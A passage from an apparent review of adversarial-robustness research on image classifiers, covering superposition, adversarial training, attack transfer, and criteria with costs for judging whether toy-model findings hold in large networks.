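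Let w_c be the direction for class c in the bottleneck. In the toy network, an attack from a source class s to a target class t affects every other class according to its overlap with w_t − w_s. The group calculated this predicted effect from the weights alone:

$$r_c = w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s)$$

They then took real PGD attacks and measured how far each perturbation δ pushed the image towards each class:

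$$a_c = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\cdot\delta$$

where z_c is the score for class c. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The table gives the average correlation between r and a over all classes except the source and target, whose effects the attack fixes in advance. MLP-Mixer is an image classifier with neither convolutions nor attention.

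| Images and network | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, transformer | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

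The trend is the same in every row. The ResNet-50s kept between 94.5% and 97.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at all four widths, so the trend isn't a side effect of accuracy lost to a narrow bottleneck. The toy prediction about the structure of attacks therefore carries over to three kinds of deep network, even though many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the bottleneck.

The correlation of 0.89 should be judged against what one would expect without the theory, which is well above zero. The class scores are a linear function of the bottleneck activations. For a small perturbation, a_c is therefore close to w_c·Δh, where Δh is the change in those activations, and the correlation mostly measures whether Δh points along w_t − w_s. With ten classes in two dimensions, Δh has few other directions available. The average overlap between the class directions was 0.61, which is what ten evenly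 spaced directions in a plane would give. A successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so Δh must lie within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. Even a direction chosen at random from that range would give an average correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7.

The low correlation at ten dimensions also has a geometric explanation. The average overlap there was 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a symmetric arrangement in which every pair of classes overlaps equally, the ten-class version of three directions placed 120 degrees apart. In that arrangement, every other class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so r is nearly the same for all of them and there is almost no variation to predict. The observed correlations still exceed the random baseline in the narrow bottlenecks, so the theory adds some predictive power, but much of the drop from 0.89 to 0.16 would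 occur in any classifier with these class directions.

The group found a similar pattern without a bottleneck. They trained transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions.

| Weight decay | Dimensions that hold 95% of the variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
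| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

A network can thus develop strong interference between classes even when it has plenty of room to avoid it. But at the group's standard weight decay of 0.1, the correlation is only 0.14, and the effect became strong at seven times that weight decay. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may inadvertently make networks more vulnerable. The table doesn't test this, because it shows how attacks are structured, not how often they succeed.

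### Predicting an attack without explaining its success

For the CIFAR-10 transformers with a bottleneck, the group also measured accuracy under attack at 2/255 and on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
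| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

In the image classifiers, robust accuracy hardly changed as the overlap fell by four-fifths. Going from five classes per dimension to one raised it by 2.3 points, whereas in the two-dimensional toy networks, going from four classes per dimension to one raised it from 11.1% to 98.7%. Even the 2.3-point gain disappears after adjusting for clean accuracy. Of the images each classifier got right without an attack, the one with two dimensions still got 20% right under attack, and the one with ten dimensions only 15%.

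Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that adversarial fragility isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rises and falls with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stays low throughout. The argument is fair, but the same figures are evidence against overlap between classes being the main cause. When the group removed nearly all of the exploitable overlap from the last layer, attacks worked about as well as before.

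The most likely reason is that the attacker had another weakness to exploit. If small changes to the pixels can move the bottleneck activations a long way, an attacker can push an image into any class, however well the class directions are arranged. The arrangement then determines which other classes the attack disturbs on the way. The correlation measures this effect, so it can appear even if the arrangement has nothing to do with why the attack succeeds.

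The experiment could understate the role of superposition in two ways. First, nearly every attack succeeds at a budget of 2/255, so a difference between the networks might show only at a smaller budget. Second, the bottleneck changes the overlap between classes in one layer, while the features in all the earlier layers may also be in superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference could build up from layer to layer, with each disturbed feature disturbing more features in the next. The results for the last layer neither support nor refute this.

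*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* shows that compressing a network can create a few very sensitive directions in its activations, which an attacker can exploit. This related explanation doesn't mention features, and it could account for harm from heavy weight decay just as well. Stevinson's group replies that two networks compressed to the same number of dimensions can still have different best attacks, because their features are arranged differently. The reply is correct about the structure of attacks, but it leaves open which explanation better accounts for how often they succeed.

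### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition makes networks fragile, one might expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks and on ResNet-18, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They varied the number of classes and network width, and compared F before and after adversarial training.

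Whether F rose or fell depended on the task and the network. With two classes, F rose up to twofold. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, and more on Fashion-MNIST than on the easier MNIST. F was more likely to rise in wider networks. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Cutting the network to a quarter of its width eliminated the growth in the deep layers.

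The group's explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attack, whereas a full network loses some. The pattern has exceptions. On three-class tasks, F often rose with mild adversarial training and fell with stronger training, and some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class ones. Still, the results contradict the rule that adversarial training removes features. They also make it unlikely that Elimadi's toy result, in which adversarial training always dropped the small features and added none, holds for wide image classifiers.

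The paper lists attack budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for CIFAR-10 without naming the norm, although the other settings match the usual ℓ∞ attacks. These budgets are normal for MNIST but very large for CIFAR-10, and they don't fit the paper's other figures. The CIFAR-10 attack takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can move a pixel by at most 0.08 from its starting value. In the widest ResNet, F rises at a rate of nearly 80 times its original value per unit of ε, which would make it about 25 times as large at ε = 0.3, but the paper describes increases of up to fourfold. A largest budget of around 8/255 would fit both the steps and the increase, so the group probably used that.

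The autoencoders had four directions for every channel of a layer, and F can't exceed the number of directions, so a layer whose feature count rose fourfold must have begun with at most about one effective feature per channel. By the group's definition, that layer wasn't in superposition before adversarial training. The growth may have at least partly filled unused capacity without forcing features to overlap more. The ResNet-18 result is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can increase the number of features, but weaker evidence that it can increase superposition.

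This is also a problem for the superposition account. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are extremely fragile at the usual perturbation budget. If the proxy is right, this network's deep layers had little or no superposition, so the fragility must come from the earlier layers or from something else.

### How to decide between the two findings

Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition after adversarial training, and Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in some of the same kinds of layer. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

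| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10 and smaller tasks, 2 to 10 classes |
| Deepest network | ResNet-18, with the widths of a ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 at several widths |
| Adversarial training | ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5 | PGD, apparently ℓ∞ |
| Autoencoder | TopK, 8 directions per unit | activity penalty, 4 directions per unit |
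| Proxy measure | reconstruction error at fixed sparsity | effective features, F |
| After adversarial training | error falls | F falls or rises, depending on task and width |

The two results may not conflict. ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so the rule proposed by Bereska's group would allow a reduction there. The proxies can also disagree about the same layer. If a layer has 100 equally common features and only one is active on any image, F is 100, and an autoencoder that may use eight directions per image can reconstruct the layer perfectly. If a second layer has 20 equally common features and 15 are active at a time, F is only 20, but eight directions will usually leave a large error. If adversarial training turned the second layer into the first, one group would report less superposition and the other more. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the two measurements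 don't settle how common the toy mechanism is in deep networks.

Applying both proxies to the same networks would separate these possibilities. One could train ResNet-18s of several widths on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same attack norm, and fit the same autoencoders to all of them. If the error falls while F rises in the wide CIFAR-10 networks, the disagreement comes from the proxies, but if the proxies agree on each dataset, it comes from the task. The rule from Bereska's group, unlike Gorton and Lewis's account, also predicts that adversarial training should begin to add features in a sufficiently wide ImageNet network.

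Even a clear answer would only show what adversarial training does to superposition. Testing whether superposition makes classifiers fragile requires changing the overlap between features while keeping as much else as possible fixed. Bereska's group suggests limiting superposition through the design of the network and then measuring robustness. The bottleneck used by Stevinson's group already does this for the last layer, but their networks had other weaknesses that were easier to exploit. An adversarially trained network would be a better test because its other weaknesses are harder to exploit. If narrowing the bottleneck there lowered robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy, it would be the first direct evidence that feature overlap causes a measurable share of a realistic classifier's fragility.

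### Attack transfer between robust networks

The toy networks also suggested an explanation for attack transfer, which is that an adversarial example made for one network fools a second if both networks arrange their features in the same way. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied transfer between ImageNet classifiers. They adversarially trained 36 architectures at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and compared them with normally trained versions of the same networks.

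Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so they made attacks on eight smaller networks and tried them on 16 larger ones. Half of each group was adversarially trained. The MIG attack follows gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph, which helps it transfer between architectures. The perturbation budget was 16/255. Each figure below is an average over 32 pairs of networks and 2,000 photographs, and lower accuracy means the attacks transferred better.

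| Network used to make the attack | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks made on robust networks transferred better to both kinds of target. The fairest comparisons are within a column, because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate to begin with. The choice of source network made a difference of 35 points against those targets, but only six against ordinary ones.

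Awad and colleagues think that robust networks rely on the same visible features, such as the head, body and legs of an ostrich, so an attack on those features works against many networks. Ordinary networks depend more on fine textures that vary from one network to the next. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from comparing which pixels most influenced a few networks.

The result is consistent with the superposition account. An attack on a toy network without overlap has to change the evidence itself, which would affect any other network that uses the same evidence. If adversarial training reduces interference, attacks on robust networks should rely more on changing the evidence and should transfer better. But an account based on shared useful features, like the one from Ilyas's group, predicts the same thing without superposition. Awad's group didn't measure how similarly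 the networks arrange their features, so the result doesn't support one account over the other.

The perturbations were also large. The attack budget was 16/255, eight times the one used in training, and the adversarially trained networks had little robustness left even at 5/255. A DenseNet-121 trained this way, for example, classified 63.5% of clean photographs correctly but only 8.1% under PGD at 5/255. Attacks at 16/255 may erase or redraw visible parts of the object, which could easily fool many networks. The advantage of robust source networks might be smaller at the budgets that most robustness tests use.

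A sharper test could compare how well attacks transfer within two sets of CIFAR-10 transformers from Stevinson and colleagues. The transformers trained from scratch with different random seeds arranged the classes in very similar ways, with cats close to dogs, for example. The correlation between the overlaps of different networks was 0.99 in the tightest bottleneck and 0.80 in the widest. When the group started from a transformer already trained on more than 14 million ImageNet photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. The toy account predicts that attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks. If they transferred just as well, a shared arrangement of the classes couldn't be the main reason that attacks transfer.

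## Criteria for judging whether a toy finding will carry over

Outside robustness research, small experiments have sometimes predicted the behaviour of much larger networks and sometimes misled the people who relied on them. Both the successes and the failures are useful for judging whether a toy result about adversarial examples will carry over.

### Small experiments as guides to large networks

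Teams that train large transformers have reported that training can fail at settings that worked for smaller models. Training broke down in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters because the attention logits, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the others, grew too large. The researchers fixed this by normalising the values from which the network computes the logits. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, and found that the same normalisation fixed it.

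Every run in which the largest attention logit passed about 10,000 had failed. The group then fitted a curve to the smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained one without the remedy, and it failed, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

These small models were informative partly because Wortsman and colleagues started from a failure that others had already seen in large models and had a setting that could produce it in small ones. They could also read the attention logits directly from a network of any size, whereas superposition in a real classifier has to be estimated. Finally, they tested their prediction on a model larger than any they had used to make it.

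Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, argues for small experiments in general, comparing them to the use of fruit flies in genetics. His dataset, MNIST-1D, contains sequences of 40 numbers generated from digit-like templates. On ordinary MNIST, a linear classifier scores 94% and fully connected and convolutional networks score over 99%, so the dataset hardly separates them. On MNIST-1D the three score 32%, 68% and 94%. This toy is informative because the experimenter can remove the supposed cause of the difference and see what happens. Shuffling the positions in every sequence lowers the convolutional network's score to 56% and leaves the other two unchanged, which confirms that the convolutional network's advantage comes from using the order of the inputs.

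MNIST-1D was less reliable for choosing a design. Greydanus used it to optimise an activation function, the rule by which a unit turns its total input into an output. The optimised function clearly beat ReLU and other standard functions on MNIST-1D, but was only average on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

How much smaller an experiment can be depends on what it measures. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared small and large models on two kinds of measurement, neither involving adversarial attacks. They first trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text and compared their losses. Ranking the collections by loss gave much the same order for models trained with 175 times less compute as for the largest models. With 370 times less, the agreement was weaker on two of six tests. They also estimated how individual training images affect a ResNet's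 outputs. On ImageNet, estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target scored 0.19 out of a possible 1, only slightly below the 0.21 for estimates from the target itself, though both scores were low.

Small experiments can also rank alternatives incorrectly. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better, while a very low learning rate gave rankings that agreed closely with those of a larger, carefully tuned model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better when its training text was repeated 36 times rather than 24, but a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24 repetitions.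 Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed this reversal. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models alone can't establish that a result holds at a larger scale.

### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| The claim names its kind | It states a possibility, direction, size, mechanism or intervention, and a budget | No result could contradict it |
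| Its assumptions can be measured in real data | Real images have the assumed property to the required degree | They lack it, or nobody can measure it |
| The effect survives stronger attacks and new seeds | The difference remains and is larger than the variation between seeds | It disappears under a longer or different attack, or in many seeds |
| It changes smoothly over intermediate scales | It keeps its direction at three or more sizes and follows a trend | It reverses or fades to nothing |
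| It makes a prediction that rival accounts do not | The prediction holds in a real classifier | Every account predicts the same result |
| Its proxy works where the truth is known | The full measuring procedure gives the right answer in a toy | The proxy is merely plausible |
| Someone has changed the cause directly | Changing it in a realistic network changes robustness | The evidence is a correlation, or the change does little |

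The criteria about precise claims and strong attacks come mainly from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences. Three others correspond to kinds of validity that König and colleagues distinguish: external validity (whether a result holds at the target scale), construct validity (whether a measurement captures what it is meant to) and internal validity (whether the supposed cause produces the effect). The criteria about measurable assumptions and distinctive predictions come from the disputes over concentration and non-robust features.

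A claim about what makes existing classifiers fragile must meet nearly all seven criteria, but a counterexample needs only a precise statement and a sound attack.

To test an attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that it doesn't succeed more often. They also suggest removing the defence, or building a deliberately fragile network, to confirm that the attack works when it should. Researchers who run several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

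The guidelines come with a warning that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the same is true of the seven criteria. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 published defences. Almost all the inventors had tried attacks adapted to their own defence, yet the group found attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences.

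Measuring a theorem's assumption on real data can show that the theorem applies but explains little. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) approximates CIFAR-10 with a network that generates pictures from 100 random numbers. On this approximation, any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the pictures by a change whose norm is at most a tenth of the picture's norm. But a change about ten times smaller fooled one of the most robust networks of the time, so the theorem left most of that network's fragility unexplained.

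The mislabelled images from Ilyas and colleagues are a good example of a distinctive prediction, since a network could not have learned to classify ordinary photographs from meaningless noise. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained on random target classes scored 55% and the one trained on the next class in the list scored 44%, so the result didn't depend on peculiarities of the original test set.

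A proxy that works in a toy network also needs to be tested with the methods available for a real one. In toy networks, Bereska and colleagues compared their count of effective features with an older measure based on squared weights. Both were almost perfect when calculated from the toy network's own weights. When the group used a sparse autoencoder instead, as they would have to in a real network, their own measure still worked, but the older one gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the right answers were between 1 and 4.

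Researchers can check attacks in a similar way, since accuracy under attack is itself a proxy for exact robust accuracy. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that modifies a defended classifier so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. Researchers can use this test on networks too large for an exact solution.

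### How the main cases fare

| Criterion | Defences tuned on MNIST | Need for more data | Accuracy trade-off | Concentration | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | intervention | direction and rate | mechanism | limit on all classifiers | varies by paper |
| Measurable assumptions | true of MNIST only | not met on CIFAR-10 | still disputed | measured, too weak | estimated by proxy |
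| Stronger attacks, new seeds | many failed | direction survived | direction survived | proof, no attack needed | direction survived in toys |
| Intermediate scales | often lost on CIFAR-10 | rate untested | size varies widely | strong only on spheres | direction can reverse |
| Distinctive prediction | rarely any | labels unnecessary, but rivals agree | mislabelled images | none confirmed | which classes attacks disturb |
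| Validated proxy | not needed | not needed | not needed | yes, on a known cloud | yes, in toys |
| Cause changed directly | yes, often without benefit | yes, with clear gains | partly | no | last layer only, little effect |

The claim by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more data carries over best, even though real images don't meet the conditions of their theorem. Researchers could test it directly by adding images, retraining a realistic classifier and attacking it again. This suggests that direct intervention deserves more weight than the other criteria. If changing the cause has the predicted effect in a real network, it matters less that photographs don't fit the toy model's assumptions, at least for the direction of the effect.

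The table can't show that the criteria work, because some of the criteria come from the cases it lists. A fairer test would apply them to new toy findings before anyone knows the results at scale.

### An invented claim, tested from start to finish

Suppose a researcher designs a new activation function and tries it in a network with 20 hidden units. PGD fools the network on 40% of the inputs it normally gets right when the units use ReLU, and on 20% when they use the new function. The researcher announces that the function halves vulnerability because it is smooth, whereas ReLU has a sharp bend at zero. The experiments below are in rough order of cost:

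1. Write the claim down, which costs nothing. It contains an intervention (use the new function), a size (half) and a mechanism (smoothness), and it needs a norm and a budget. Stop if the researcher can't name a result that would contradict it.
2. Attack the same network harder, which takes minutes. Double the steps, add random starts and an attack without gradients, and plant some adversarial examples to check that the attack finds them. Stop if the two functions turn out to be equally vulnerable.
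3. Check the assumption in a real classifier, also in minutes. If the new function differs from ReLU only for inputs between −1 and 1, count how often the units of a downloaded classifier receive such inputs. Stop if they hardly ever do.
4. Retrain both versions with 20 seeds, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each. This takes an hour or so. Stop if the gap is no larger than the variation between seeds.
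5. Test the explanation in the small network, for about the same cost. Try a function that is smooth but bends sharply and another that has a corner but bends very little. If smoothness makes no difference, drop the mechanism but keep testing the intervention.
6. Adversarially train networks of three widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then one on larger photographs, over several days. Stop if the gain reverses or disappears.
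7. Write down the gain that the trend predicts for ImageNet, then adversarially train two large networks that differ only in the activation function. This may take weeks. If there is no gain, the intervention has failed. If there is a gain of the wrong size, only the direction has carried over.

The activation function "k-winners-take-all" appeared robust until it was tested with a suitable attack. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to a picture switch units on and off and make the gradient useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of each picture at every step, accuracy fell to 0.16%, which is worse than adversarial training without the function.

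In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function, raised the robust accuracy of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 33% to 42.3% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the benefit to low curvature, meaning that the function bends gently, so smoothness itself may not be the reason. A function with a corner could also reduce overfitting if its slope changed little there, and smooth functions that bent sharply could do worse than ReLU.

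The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported that SiLU added 0.8 points, or 1.13 points when the networks also trained on unlabelled images. The ranking of the other functions changed with the extra data. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that the benefit of smooth functions also depends on weight decay and the training method, so the invented test tunes each version separately.

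SiLU's gain was 0.8 points at an intermediate scale but nine points on ImageNet. Part of that difference may come from training, since the ImageNet networks were trained against weak attacks. Still, a small gain at an intermediate scale is a poor reason to abandon a change. Better reasons are a reversal of the effect or a gain that vanishes once both versions are well tuned.

### What the tests cost

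Toy models would save little compute if every toy result needed a full test on ImageNet, and many researchers lack the compute for such a test. *CAT* (2023), which proposes a form of adversarial training, leaves out ImageNet because of the "very high training cost" and uses Tiny ImageNet instead.

Tests at intermediate scales take much less compute than a full-scale run, and most weak claims should fail there before that run begins. Suppose each step up in scale takes ten times as much compute. The three steps below the largest then take 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001, or about 11%, of the compute for a single full-scale run. With five seeds at each step, they take about 56%.

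Some datasets also let researchers change one thing at a time. Imagenette has only ten classes and 9,469 training images, about 135 times fewer than ImageNet, but its photographs are full-sized. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used seven-step PGD for adversarial training on Imagenette, but a single step on ImageNet to save time. The Imagenette results mostly matched those on CIFAR-10, despite the much larger images. Imagenette can therefore help test whether an effect depends on image size, but not whether it holds with 1,000 classes.

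Downloading trained ImageNet networks takes even fewer resources, but the networks usually differ in more than the supposed cause, so they are better for checking a toy model's assumptions than for testing causes. For example, König and colleagues note that newer language models have both newer designs and different training data, so comparing them with older models can't separate the effects of the two.

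Tests at intermediate scales would also miss an effect that begins only above a certain size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some language benchmarks, accuracy rises above chance only in models trained with a lot of compute. Sometimes the choice of measure hides a trend. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models' losses could track those of large models even on tests where the small models were only guessing. For adversarial examples, the distance to the nearest error may likewise reveal a trend when robust accuracy is near zero at every scale.
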